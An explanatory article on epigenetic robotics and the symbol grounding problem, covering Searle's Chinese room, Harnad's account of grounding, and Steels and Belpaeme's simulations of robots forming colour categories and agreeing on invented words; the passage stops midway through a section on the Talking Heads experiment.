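# Epigenetic robotics and embodied learning as a route to meaning in artificial agents

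## The grounding objection and the robots built to meet it

Epigenetic robotics is the study of robots whose abilities develop in stages, through a body that acts in a physical and social environment. Psychologists contribute findings about how children develop, and roboticists use machines to test theories of development. Some people in or near the field also think that a machine that acquires categories and words through its own body, in contact with the world and other agents, could come to have symbols that mean something to the machine itself.

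The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols in a machine can have meaning for the machine itself and not only for the people who interpret them. It goes back to *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in which the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem and gave it its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Luc Steels, who ran artificial intelligence laboratories in Brussels and Paris, has made the best-known case that robots can solve it. His robots look at simple scenes, sort what they see, and play games with one another in which they make up words for it. In 2008 he published a chapter titled *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*

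### Some terms

A symbol is a sign tied to what it stands for by convention. Steels contrasts symbols with signs that work by resemblance, as a statue of a saint does, or by cause, as smoke does when it indicates fire. The word "ball" neither resembles a ball nor is caused by one, so a hearer has to know the convention. Harnad (2003), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as his paper, adds that a symbol must belong to a system with rules for combining symbols by their shapes. The numeral "2" doesn't look like two of anything, and the rules of written arithmetic operate on it without regard to quantity. Programmers use the word "symbol" for something simpler. In the programming language Lisp, it is an address in memory that leads to a stored name and some properties. A program may hold thousands of these, but as Steels points out, we can't conclude from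 this whether any of them is a sign in the ordinary sense.

A category is an internal means of sorting sensory input. Someone who can reliably tell the horses in a field from the mules and donkeys has the category horse, however their brain does it. The category is distinct from the word "horse".

Searle defines intentionality as the feature by which certain mental states are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. Beliefs and desires have it, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular does not. The intentional content of a state is what the state is about, and it allows the state to be correct or mistaken. The belief that it is raining is correct if rain is falling and mistaken if the noise at the window came from a garden sprinkler. An English speaker and a Chinese speaker can share this belief although their sentences for it have entirely different forms, which is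 why Searle says that content, not form, defines a belief. The possibility of error is the demanding requirement, because something can carry information without being able to be mistaken, as smoke does about fire.

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because somebody wrote it and somebody will read it. It has derived intentionality, which is aboutness that users or designers lend to a system. The shopper's thought that there is no milk left needs no reader, so it has original intentionality, which is aboutness that a system has by itself. Harnad holds that the numerals in a running desk calculator mean as little, in themselves, as numerals on paper. People also say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and Searle says we talk this way because tools are extensions of our purposes. Nearly everyone accepts that the door has only derived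 intentionality, but people disagree about whether the same is true of every machine with a program.

### The Chinese room and the robot reply

Searle argued against a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. His example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, even though the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held general information about what happens in restaurants.

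To test whether this amounts to understanding, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters in one batch to characters in another and for handing certain characters back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the characters he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program". In time he becomes so quick, and the rules so good, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese.

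Searle has everything the program gives the computer, yet he does not understand the story, so he concludes that running the program is not sufficient for understanding. The same applies to any program, since a person could carry out its steps without knowing what the symbols mean. If the people outside ask him about stories in English, he answers equally well, but in that case he knows what the words mean.

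Searle held that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the causal powers of a brain would think too. He also believed that intentionality is a biological phenomenon that depends on its chemistry as much as lactation or photosynthesis does, though he allowed that some other chemistry might also produce it. This belief is separate from the Chinese room argument and less convincing. One can accept that no program is sufficient for understanding and still doubt that understanding requires something like brain tissue.

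The reply Searle discussed first, and at greatest length, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Harnad, who sides with Searle, grants that this answer appeals to consciousness, because Searle trusts that he would be aware of understanding Chinese if he did. A critic who thinks understanding could occur in a person without their noticing will not be persuaded.

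Another reply, which Searle associated with Yale, is the one roboticists later acted on. In this reply, the computer is placed inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and its program operates the robot so that it does something very much like perceiving, walking about, hammering nails and eating. According to the reply, such a robot would have genuine understanding because its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for.

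Searle points out that this reply already gives up strong AI, because adding causal relations with the outside world to the program concedes that cognition is more than symbol manipulation. He also argues that the addition does not help. He imagines himself back in the room, with the room now inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors in the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He still matches shapes by rule, so the sensors give him only more uninterpreted symbols. He calls himself the robot's homunculus, after the little man that bad theories of perception place inside the head, except that he doesn't know what is going on. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves as it does because of its wiring and its program.

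Searle admitted that people would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a human being over a wide enough range and they knew nothing else about it. If they learned that a man inside was shuffling meaningless characters, he argued, they would take it for an ingenious dummy. Whether his answer to the robot reply succeeds is still disputed. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, objects that sensing and moving, unlike computing, depend on the hardware that does them, so Searle cannot "become" the robot by executing its program.

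### Harnad's dictionary and his three representations

Harnad treated the Chinese room as one illustration of a more general difficulty, and added another. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every string of characters you looked up would lead only to more characters. This would be hard, though perhaps not impossible. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from little more, but they already had a first language, and they knew a good deal about the world and about what ancient people were likely to write. Now suppose you had to learn Chinese as your first language from the same dictionary, which is the position of a machine that has only symbols. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and having all of Chinese literature to read as well would not help.

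Harnad defines a symbol system as tokens with arbitrary shapes and explicit rules that combine them by shape alone, where people can systematically interpret the whole as being about something. He considers all of these conditions necessary. A thermostat acts as if it followed the rule "heat when it is below 70 degrees", but it has no symbols in his sense because the rule is not written anywhere in it. The grounding problem arises because an interpretation may fit a system perfectly and still be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as the meanings of the words in a book are. Harnad asks how the interpretation could become "intrinsic to the system" instead. He adds in a footnote that this is a problem for models of the mind and not for artificial intelligence in general, since an automated dictionary can be useful without understanding anything.

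Defenders of the symbolic view, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that the symbols only need to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this left out nearly all of the difficulty. Connecting a camera to a store of symbols is easy, but explaining how a system picks out horses, and not mules, in the camera's images is most of the work of a theory of cognition.

Harnad's own proposal therefore builds up from the senses. The lowest level consists of iconic representations, which are analogue copies of what falls on the sense organs; for a horse, these are copies of the shapes it casts on the retina. A system can tell two things apart by laying one copy over another and registering the mismatch. It cannot yet identify what a thing is, because there are endlessly many such copies and the shapes of horses blend into those of other animals without a boundary. Identification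 requires categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate the members of a category from whatever one might confuse with them. Evolution could not have anticipated every category that people need, so people must learn most of them. Harnad suggested that a neural network might do this learning by receiving the copies with their names and adjusting its connections until it named them correctly.

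Symbolic representations, which are strings of names, come last. Harnad's example is the zebra. Suppose a person has learned from experience to identify and name horses and stripes, and is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The new symbol is defined only by two others, but it inherits their connection to the world, so someone who has never seen a zebra could in principle recognise one on first meeting. This is the kind of dictionary entry that was useless on the merry-go-round, and it is useful now because "horse" and "stripes" no longer lead only to further words. Harnad thought that combination alone could produce the rest of a language, given a large enough stock of elementary names.

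Harnad allows talk of meaning only when names combine into propositions, such as that a zebra is a horse with stripes. In his account, an icon of a horse does not mean a horse any more than a camera image does, and neither does a category with a name attached. A system that produces "horse" whenever a horse appears has a reliable response, but he calls a list of such responses "just an inert taxonomy". Much of the robotic work applies a looser standard. In the colour game with which Steels illustrates his solution, the agents name a category with a single invented word, although Steels also reports experiments on grammar.

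### A link to the world and a meaning of one's own

Harnad's wording contains two demands that are easy to confuse. First, the system must be able to pick out the things its symbols refer to without a person's help. Second, its symbols must mean something to the system itself, so that the word "horse" is meaningful to the system and not just to us.

In 1990 Harnad proposed tests only for the link between symbols and their referents. The system has to meet the definition of a symbol system, and it has to be able to tell apart, name and describe everything in the world that its symbols stand for. If it passes, he says, its behaviour fixes the interpretation of its symbols, and their meanings are intrinsic to the system. He adds that passing does not guarantee subjective meaning, though for a system with human-scale capacities it is as close as anyone can hope to get. In his 2003 encyclopedia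 entry, Harnad uses "grounding" for the capacity to pick out referents, which he calls necessary for meaning but doubts is sufficient. Even a robot that lived among people for a lifetime without detection might be a zombie to which nothing meant anything.

The photoelectric cell in Searle's example of an automatic door responds to approaching people without an interpreter, so the door has a small link to the world, but nobody supposes that this means anything to the door. Since a small link is easy to get, the question is whether more of it, or a better kind, would add up to meaning. Harnad is hopeful but does not promise that it would, while Searle thinks no amount would be enough.

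Steels takes a third position by redefining the second demand. He points to Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. To do this, Shakey had to perceive the room, build a model of it, parse the sentence, make a plan and execute it. So a robot was dealing with symbols linked to the world years before Searle wrote. Steels concedes to Searle that people had done the real work, since Nils Nilsson and Shakey's other designers had thought out what "big" and "pyramid" meant in terms of sensor readings and programmed the result. Steels thinks the fair version of the objection is that computers cannot generate their own semantics. To meet it, a robot must set up its own semiotic network, his name for an agent's scored links between objects, sensations, categories and words.

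Steels' version can be tested experimentally, while the demand for meaning to the machine cannot, or at least not obviously. Whether a robot made its own connections is a question about their origin, not about whether they mean anything to the robot now, so a robot might satisfy Steels without answering Searle's objection. Steels also limits the claim to words whose use a perceptual procedure can settle, setting aside words like "serendipity" and "holy water".

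"Grounding" has since acquired further senses, which adds to the confusion. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes perceptual contact with the world, reliable channels of information from it, and participation in a community whose members give each other reasons.

### The workshop at Lund

The name "epigenetic robotics" dates from a workshop in Lund, Sweden, on 17 and 18 September 2001. In the opening paper, *Introduction*, Zlatev and Balkenius (2001) wrote that true intelligence, in animals and possibly in machines, presupposes three properties. The system must have a body, be situated in a physical and social environment, and go through a long development in which its interactions with that environment give rise to increasingly complex cognitive structures.

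Zlatev and Balkenius took the word "epigenesis" from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development, who used it for development that depends mainly on the interaction between organism and environment and less on genes. Piaget had stressed sensorimotor interaction, such as grasping and looking. Zlatev and Balkenius thought social interaction was at least as important, and for this they drew on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Other researchers were meanwhile using the name "developmental robotics" for much the same work. Berthouze and Prince (2003), in *Introduction*, the opening paper of the third epigenetic robotics meeting, kept "epigenetic" to mark their focus on developmental psychology.

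At Lund, Hideki Kozima and Hiroyuki Yano described Infanoid, a humanoid robot with a body like a three-year-old's. Its builders gave it reflexes, drives, values and learning mechanisms, and hoped that goal-directed behaviour, shared attention, imitation and finally language would emerge from its interactions with people and things. Giorgio Metta and colleagues showed another humanoid, Babybot, and were trying to use it to reproduce a developmental process. Not everyone at the meeting thought a body was necessary. Anat Treister-Goren and Jason Hutchens had a "child machine" called HAL that learned language only from typed exchanges with human trainers, and they claimed that it used language at the level of an eighteen-month-old. Zlatev and Balkenius remark that HAL's guiding assumptions contradict those of most of the other participants.

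Researchers in epigenetic robotics discussed Searle's objection from the start. Tom Ziemke, one of the invited speakers, began with the Chinese room and argued that no existing artificial system had a basis for intrinsic meaning. Zlatev was also pessimistic about existing systems, but not about the field's prospects. He and Balkenius listed among the open questions whether such machines could develop true intelligence or were still only simulations that depended on an outside interpreter.

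### From Lego vehicles to language games

Steels came to the same question in a different way. In *The Talking Heads experiment*, a book he had largely written in 1999, Steels (2015) recalls asking his twelve-year-old daughter whether any of the machines she had grown up with were intelligent. She said no, because someone had programmed them, and he agreed. In his view, the chess computer Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov, showed the cleverness of the engineers who put human chess knowledge into it.

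By then Steels had been trying for more than a decade to build machines for which this would not be true. From 1985 his laboratory at the Free University of Brussels worked on behaviour-based robotics, as Rodney Brooks was doing at MIT around the same time. The aim was for intelligent behaviour to emerge from a body's direct interaction with its surroundings, without programming human knowledge into it. The Brussels group built vehicles from Lego bricks, small motors and home-made sensors, and set up an artificial ecosystem for them with David McFarland of Oxford. The vehicles could recharge at a station, but lamps drained the same energy supply, so the vehicles had to keep dimming them by pushing against the cylinders that held them. Visitors saw the robots help each other and compete, but critics saw no more than the intelligence of a rat, and Steels agreed with them.

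Steels found a way past this problem in the summer of 1995, while visiting Sony's computer science laboratory in Tokyo. He thought that language might be the missing ingredient, the means by which human intelligence builds on itself, and that it might arise as other complex order does. He had been simulating how ants form paths, as part of artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers and robots. In an ant colony, many small local interactions produce a pattern that no individual planned, and he proposed to explain a shared vocabulary in the same way.

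Steels based the form of his experiments on the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who treated meaning as a matter of the part that words play in social life. In Steels's work, a language game is a scripted exchange in which two agents use words to reach a shared goal in a shared scene, such as drawing the other's attention to one of several objects. In the Talking Heads experiment, which opened to the public in Antwerp in June 1999, agents looked through movable cameras at geometric figures on a white board and played language games in pairs. Steels and his colleagues programmed the basic architecture, but Steels says the agents constructed the categories and the language themselves.

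The two movements had some contact. Zlatev's (2001) call for papers for Lund, circulated under the title *Epigenetic Robotics*, listed Steels as an invited speaker, although the published volume has papers by Irene Pepperberg, Chris Sinha and Ziemke instead. One of the Lund papers, by Jean Baillie and Chrystopher Nehaniv, closely resembles the work done in Brussels. In their simulation, agents pointed at one another and uttered sounds. The agents attended to each other only some of the time but still settled on a largely shared set of names.

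But the epigenetic robots that deal with language mostly learn a human one, as a child does, while Steels' agents invent their own. Steels argues that if a robot learns English from examples, people have chosen the examples and supplied both the words and the way of dividing up the world that goes with them, so "the semantics are still coming from us humans". The same objection would apply to the neural network in Harnad's proposal, which needs someone to give it names. In practice the distinction wasn't strict, since people who logged in to the Talking Heads over the Internet could teach the agents words. Steels also compares the agents to two-year-old twins, who develop a private language when they play together and lose it as adults talk to them more.

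## How a robot forms categories without being given them

An agent that invents its own words needs categories for them to name, and Steels requires that neither a programmer nor a teacher supply these ready-made. His solution is the discrimination game, a task that an agent can both set and score itself.

### Telling one thing from the rest

A single agent plays the game. It looks at a scene with several objects, called the context, and picks one as the topic. It works out some sensory values for every object, such as height or colour, then searches its categories for one that fits the topic and none of the other objects. If it finds one, the game succeeds and the agent strengthens that category. If it finds none, the game fails and the agent changes its set of categories, usually by adding to it. A new agent has no categories, so it fails at first and starts creating them in response.

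The agent can test its categories without being told whether it was right. Suppose it must distinguish a tomato from a lemon and a lime on the same table. If it tries a category that covers the tomato, it can check whether the category also covers the lemon or the lime. But any category that covers only the tomato succeeds, so if the tomato is also the leftmost object, "left" works as well as "red".

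Steels argues that categories begin with differences, although people usually suppose that a category collects what its members have in common. His example is the word "large". Nearly any object is large compared with something, so large things have almost nothing in common. A learner that looked for a shared feature in thousands of examples would find accidental similarities of colour and position long before it found size. A learner playing a discrimination game, which only has to tell a large block from two small ones, finds the difference much sooner. The argument is convincing for "large" and "left", which make sense only against an opposite, but less so for "horse", because horses have a lot in common and people can recognise one standing alone. Steels himself says that the game covers only the most basic way of generating meaning.

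### Cutting ranges in half

The Talking Heads agents sense each object through channels, each of which gives one number for a property such as horizontal position, height, width, area or shade of grey. The software scales these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A category is a range on one channel. At first the agent cuts a channel in the middle, so that on the area channel everything below 0.5 falls into one category, which we might call "small", and everything above it into another, "large". Later it can cut either half in two again, building a tree of finer and finer ranges.

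Steels gives the example of three objects with grey values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, where the topic is the first. The cut at 0.5 removes the object with 0.4, but the other two fall in the upper half. The next cut, at 0.75, leaves the topic alone in the range from 0.5 to 0.75, and the game succeeds. An agent that had not yet made the second cut would have failed, and would then have halved some range it had recently used without working out whether this would have saved the game. The new cut might well fall on the wrong channel. Agents can also combine ranges. In a scene with four shapes, neither "low in height" nor "wide" picked out the topic, but the two together did.

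The agents split ranges more often when they fail more. When they succeed more, they prune ranges they have hardly used, but spare new ones for a while. Steels compares this to a plant, which grows in all directions and keeps the branches that catch the light. He calls the approach selectionism and says that categories formed this way are neither inborn nor learned. By "learned" he means only the gradual extraction of a common feature from examples. In the ordinary sense the agents do learn, because what they can tell apart depends on what they have seen.

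Often more than one category passes the test. In one game with a triangle and a rectangle, the triangle was further to the left, taller and narrower. The widths, 0.437 and 0.563, fell on opposite sides of the cut by chance, and a person would hardly notice the difference. The horizontal positions, 0.167 and 0.789, were far apart. The Talking Heads therefore measure the distance between the topic and its nearest neighbour on each channel and prefer the channel where that distance is largest. They also prefer categories that have succeeded before, so a category that succeeds a few times tends to keep being chosen.

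In a simulation with computer-drawn shapes, three to six to a scene, one agent reached a 100% success rate within 500 games. Steels then tested whether the categories depended on the surroundings. An agent that saw only rectangles of a single shade divided height, width and area into fine categories. It did not divide shade or the channel that measures how much of its bounding box a shape fills, because all the rectangles had the same value in each. When Steels added circles and triangles, the agent began to divide both of these channels too, and after 500 more games it was again succeeding steadily. Agents with real cameras developed in much the same way.

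### Prototypes for colours

A range has sharp edges, but people seem to sort colours by how close they come to a best example, or prototype. Membership in the category fades with distance from the prototype. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, gave their agents categories of this kind to study how a group could develop colour categories similar enough for its members to talk about colours.

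Steels and Belpaeme ran the whole study as a computer simulation, with simulated agents instead of robots. The colour data were real spectrometer measurements of the light reflected by 1,269 matte chips from the Munsell collection, which anthropologists use to study colour words. The program turned each measurement into a point in the CIE L\*a\*b\* colour space, which has one coordinate for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Distances in this space roughly match how different two colours look to a person.

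Every agent had exactly the same perception, so perceptual differences can't explain why two agents end up with different categories. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also makes the agents more alike than people are. Jameson's *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, a commentary on the study, objected that the model leaves out much of the important variation between human perceivers. Another commentary, Harnad's *Language and the game of life* (2005), held that colour categories are unrepresentative of categories in general. That seems right, because the colour agents start with three numbers that already place similar colours close together, whereas someone learning to tell horses from mules has to find out which features to attend to.

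Each category consists of one or more units. A unit has a centre, m, and responds to a colour, x, more strongly the closer the colour lies to the centre:

z = exp(−½ · Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ) / s)²)

The sum runs over the three coordinates, and s, which sets the width of the unit, is 10. A colour exactly at the centre produces a response of 1. A colour 10 units away produces about 0.61, one 20 units away about 0.14, and one 50 units away about 0.000004. The response of the whole category is the weighted sum of the responses of its units, with weights, w, between 0 and 1:

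y = Σ wⱼ · zⱼ

Because a category can have several units, its region of colour space can be irregular. The agent assigns each colour to the category with the highest response, however weak, so once it has any categories, every colour belongs to one of them.

After a success, the agent raises the weight of each unit in the winning category by that unit's response to the topic. After a failure, if it has no categories or has succeeded in fewer than 95% of its games, it makes a new category with a single unit centred on the topic. Otherwise, it adds a unit centred on the topic to the category that fits the topic best. Then, after every game, it multiplies all its weights by a decay factor, α, so that categories it doesn't use fade. Belpaeme (2002), in *Understanding the origins of colour categories through computational modelling*, explains that this stops the agent from filling up with useless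 categories.

### One game in numbers

An example agent has three categories, each a single unit with a weight of 0.3. They are centred on a red at (50, 60, 30), a green at (50, −40, 20) and a blue at (40, 0, −50), but the agent has no names for them. It now sees a red at (50, 50, 30), a green at (50, −40, 40), a blue at (40, 0, −40) and a yellow at (80, 0, 70).

| Colour in view | Winning category | Distance from its centre | Response |
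|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 10 | 0.18 |
| green | green | 20 | 0.04 |
| blue | blue | 10 | 0.18 |
| yellow | green | 71 | 0.000000000004 |

If the topic is the red colour, the game succeeds because no other colour in view falls into the red category. That category's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.91 before decay.

If the topic is the yellow, the game fails. The yellow lies far from all three centres, but the green category's response to it, though tiny, is still the largest of the three, so the agent puts the yellow in the same category as the green. An agent with a poor record now makes a fourth category centred on the yellow and will tell the two apart next time. An agent with a good record instead adds a unit to its green category, which then covers both green and yellow, so it would fail again on the same four colours. The 95% rule therefore keeps the number of categories down but allows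 some failures to repeat. If these pile up, the agent's record drops and it makes the new category after all.

Steels and Belpaeme describe the forgetting as slow, but they give the decay factor α as 0.1 in both the paper and its preprint. Taken literally, this means that every weight loses nine tenths of its size after each game. A category that went unused for six games would keep a millionth of its weight, and even a colour exactly at its centre would then be assigned to another category 50 units away that the agent had just used. The value doesn't fit the reported results either. Steels and Belpaeme compare agents using a measure that multiplies distances by weights. If the weights were around 0.1, agents with about ten categories would differ by less than 1 on this measure, but the paper reports more than 9.

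Most likely 0.1 is the share that a weight loses, so the program multiplied the weight by 0.9. A neglected category would then take about a hundred games to lose its colours, which agrees with the description. The slip doesn't affect the argument, but a model rebuilt from the printed value will produce agents that forget almost at once.

### Ten agents on their own

In the main run, ten agents played a total of 1,000 discrimination games without interacting. Each game used four chips at least 50 units apart. The agents' average success rose to nearly 100%, whereas agents that made categories at random would have reached about 26% by the end of the same run. The number of categories levelled off once the agents were succeeding.

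Steels and Belpaeme also tried a changing environment. The agents first saw only red, yellow, green, blue, purple, black and white. After 50 games, Steels and Belpaeme added four intermediate colours, such as a blue-green. Success dipped, but the agents added categories and recovered within about two dozen games.

Each agent finds categories that work, but different agents find different ones. Steels and Belpaeme measured this difference as the average distance between the categories of each pair of agents, which they call the category variance. It is zero if all the agents have identical categories. It has no natural unit and falls when agents have more categories, so it is mainly useful for comparisons. They ran five populations with the same settings but different random numbers. The variance was 9.2 to 9.8 within populations and 10.1 to 11.3 between them.

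Steels and Belpaeme conclude that agents in the same population share their categories to some degree because they have the same perception and surroundings. But the agents in all five populations had the same perception and surroundings, and none of them ever interacted, so there is no reason for agents from the same population to be more alike than agents from different populations. The slightly smaller distances within populations are probably an artefact of the formula for comparing two populations, which averages over every possible pair of agents. If a population is compared with itself, the pairs include each agent with itself, at a distance of zero, and with ten agents this lowers the average by a tenth. Without those pairs, the distances within populations become 10.2 to 10.9, the same range as the distances between populations.

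Steels and Belpaeme's agents had the same visual system, the same task and the same colour chips, but still divided up the colours differently. If two of them had attached the same word to their nearest equivalent categories, they would often have used it for different things. This matters for any account on which a robot gets its meanings by forming its own categories.

### Categories by descent

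Some researchers think people are born with their colour categories. Steels and Belpaeme tested a simple version of this idea, as Belpaeme had done in his doctoral thesis, *Factors influencing the origins of colour categories* (2002). In this version, each agent's genes directly fix its categories, and it learns nothing during its life. The agents play the discrimination game, and the half with the best scores survive. Each survivor leaves one copy of itself, which may have a single mutation. A mutation adds a category at a random place in colour space, removes a category, adds a unit to a category, or removes a unit from one. Mutations are not steered towards useful changes, but survivors with lower scores are more likely to have mutated copies.

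After some generations the populations could discriminate well, and this time the agents within each population had similar categories, with a variance of 0.4 or less. They agreed because a successful set of genes spreads through a population until every agent inherits it. The variance between populations was 3.7 to 6.3, because many sets of categories work and each population had evolved a different one by chance.

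Evolution was also slow. When Steels and Belpaeme repeated the test with the added colours, the agents needed about 20 generations to recover, which they estimate would take a human group of the same size at least 400 years. Their model also assumes that genes can specify a category down to the network weights, and they leave it to biologists to say whether this is plausible for people.

### Colours from photographs

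The Munsell chips are spread fairly evenly over the colours, so their distribution gives no reason to divide them in one place rather than another. In the real world some colours are more common than others, and learners who grow up among the same colours might all divide them in the same places. Yendrikhovskij had reported evidence for this. He ran a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, on colours from natural images, and the resulting groups resembled the basic colour categories of human languages.

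Steels and Belpaeme took 25,000 random pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and another 25,000 from photographs of buildings, streets, traffic and shops. Both sets contained many dull colours and few vivid ones. Agents played the discrimination game with each set until they had eleven categories on average, the number of basic colour terms that the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay had proposed in 1969. Agents that saw photographs of either kind developed more similar categories than agents that saw Munsell chips. They put several categories near grey, where most of the pixels were, and the agents with Munsell chips did not. But even agents that saw the same kind of photographs differed a good deal. The clustering algorithm gave a similar result, and its categories from photographs had about half the variance of its categories from evenly spread colours.

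The clusters did not match human colour categories well. Their correlation with the human categories (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.615 for nature photographs, 0.580 for city photographs and 0.562 for random colours. Steels and Belpaeme paired the clusters with the human categories in whatever way gave the best fit, which probably raised all three figures. The advantage of real scenes over random colours is too small to explain why people agree on colour categories. The clusters also shifted when Steels and Belpaeme used a slightly different colour space. They leave open whether a richer environment could produce the human categories, but argue that this is harder than people often assume.

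Steels and Belpaeme give firmer advice for robots. No two cameras are quite the same, and no two robots see the same things, so an engineer who relies on similar bodies and surroundings should expect the robots' categories to drift apart. Steels and Belpaeme therefore added a second game, in which one agent names a colour and another guesses which colour it means.

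## How robots agree on words for their categories

Steels and Belpaeme added the guessing game, a language game that Steels had already used in the Talking Heads experiment. The speaker first plays a discrimination game, then names the resulting category, and a hearer must point to the object the speaker means.

### The guessing game

Two agents look at the same scene, and only the speaker knows which object is the topic. The speaker finds a category that singles out the topic and utters the word it links most strongly to that category. The hearer finds the category it links most strongly to that word and points to the object that fits the category best. If that object is the topic, the speaker confirms it and the game succeeds. Otherwise the speaker points to the topic, and both agents adjust the strengths of their links.

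Steels compares this to asking for the salt at dinner. If your neighbour speaks little English and passes the salmon, you point to the salt and ask again, and your neighbour may learn the word. The Talking Heads robots had no arms, so they pointed by turning a camera towards an object and zooming in, and the other robot received the camera's direction.

The agents exchange only a word and a pointing gesture. Neither can inspect the other's categories, so a hearer may point to the right object for the wrong reason. If the speaker means "red" and the hearer takes the word to mean "left", the game still succeeds whenever the red object is on the left.

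### Making up a word

The agents start with no words. A speaker that has a category but no word for it strings together random syllables from a fixed stock and links the result to the category with a strength of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The hearer doesn't know the word, so the game fails and the speaker points to the topic. The hearer then plays its own discrimination game and links the word to whatever category singles out the topic, also at 0.5. If none of its categories does, it makes a new one, so hearing a word can lead an agent to form a new category.

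Steels describes a game from the Talking Heads in which the topic was a blue shape. The speaker had three words for blue, all with a score of zero, and picked "xagadude" at random. The hearer didn't know the word. After the speaker pointed to the shape, the hearer compared it with the two others on the board, chose blue as the distinguishing feature, and stored the word with that meaning. It could have chosen "left" instead, because the blue shape was also the leftmost.

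In the colour simulations, Steels and Belpaeme change the strengths by steps of 0.1. After a success:

- both agents add 0.1 to the link they used;
- the speaker subtracts 0.1 from the links between the word and its other categories;
- the hearer subtracts 0.1 from the links between the category and its other words.

After a failure, each agent subtracts 0.1 from the link it used.

Steels (2001), in *Language Games for Autonomous Robots*, reverses this arrangement. The speaker weakens its other words for the same meaning, and the hearer weakens the other meanings of the same word. Agents take turns in both roles, so both kinds of rival weaken under either rule, but the two rules would give different numbers in the example that follows.

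### Two words for red

Four agents, A to D, each have a category for red. One agent invented the word "bado" for it, another invented "kimu", and all four now know both words. A and B prefer "bado", and C and D prefer "kimu". The table gives each agent's strength for "bado", then for "kimu", using the 2005 rule.

| Game | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
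| 1. A says "bado" to C | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
| 2. D says "kimu" to B | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| 3. C says "bado" to B | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| 4. A says "bado" to D | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| 5. B says "bado" to D | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 |

After the fifth game all four agents prefer "bado", so none of them says "kimu" any more. Each agent weakens its link to "kimu" by 0.1 whenever it hears "bado", and the link disappears after it hears "bado" five more times. All the games succeeded because every agent understood both words throughout. The agents settled on "bado" only because its users happened to speak more often. If D had spoken in games 3 and 4, they might have settled on "kimu".

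In a larger population, chance matters mostly at the beginning. Suppose seven agents in ten prefer "bado". A hearer will then hear "bado" in about seven games out of ten and "kimu" in three, whichever word it prefers itself. Each hearing shifts the difference between the two words' strengths by 0.2, so over ten hearings "bado" gains about 0.8 on "kimu", as long as neither strength has reached 0 or 1. An agent that uses "kimu" successfully adds 0.1 to that word's strength, which slows the change. But as some agents switch, the rest hear "bado" even more often, and they switch too.

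The strengths give the more common word an advantage because they keep a record of many games. If every agent repeated the last word it had heard, on average as many agents would switch to "kimu" as to "bado", whichever word was more common, and the population would reach agreement only by random drift. Steels and Belpaeme describe the effect of the strengths as a positive feedback loop between use and success, like the one that draws ants onto a single path. No agent aims for a common vocabulary or can tell whether the population has one.

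### Words with two meanings

Agreeing on meanings is harder, because a hearer that learns a word from pointing has to guess which feature of the topic the speaker meant. In Steels and Belpaeme's example, some agents use a word for "bright" and others use it for "yellow". This may continue for a long time if the brightest object in view is usually also the only yellow one. But when a speaker uses the word for "yellow" and the hearer points to a bright blue object, the game fails, and both agents weaken the link they used between the word and its meaning. Steels and Belpaeme found that agents need this penalty to get rid of words with several meanings, whereas weakening rival links after a success gets rid of surplus words for one meaning.

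In the Talking Heads experiment, the word "bozopite" meant a large area to some agents and a large width to others. Large shapes are usually wide, so both meanings lasted until enough tall, narrow shapes turned up, and then the agents settled on area. The word "down" kept three meanings, which covered a half, a quarter and an eighth of the vertical range. A shape at the very edge of the board fits all three, so the agents rarely had a chance to discover that their meanings differed.

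Agents can communicate well without meaning quite the same thing. Steels measured how often agents in the same situation would pick out the topic with the same category. In a group of ten, the agents could nearly always find some category that worked, but their agreement on which one to use rose only to about 75%. He did not expect it to reach 100%, since a scene usually allows several good descriptions.

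### The Talking Heads between cities

The agents in the Talking Heads experiment were programs without bodies of their own. Each site had cameras facing a white board with its own arrangement of coloured shapes, and an agent could play only while it was installed in one of the cameras. In the summer of 1999 there were sites in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris, and the software sent agents between them over the Internet. Members of the public created agents on a website, named them, chose their routes and could teach them words.

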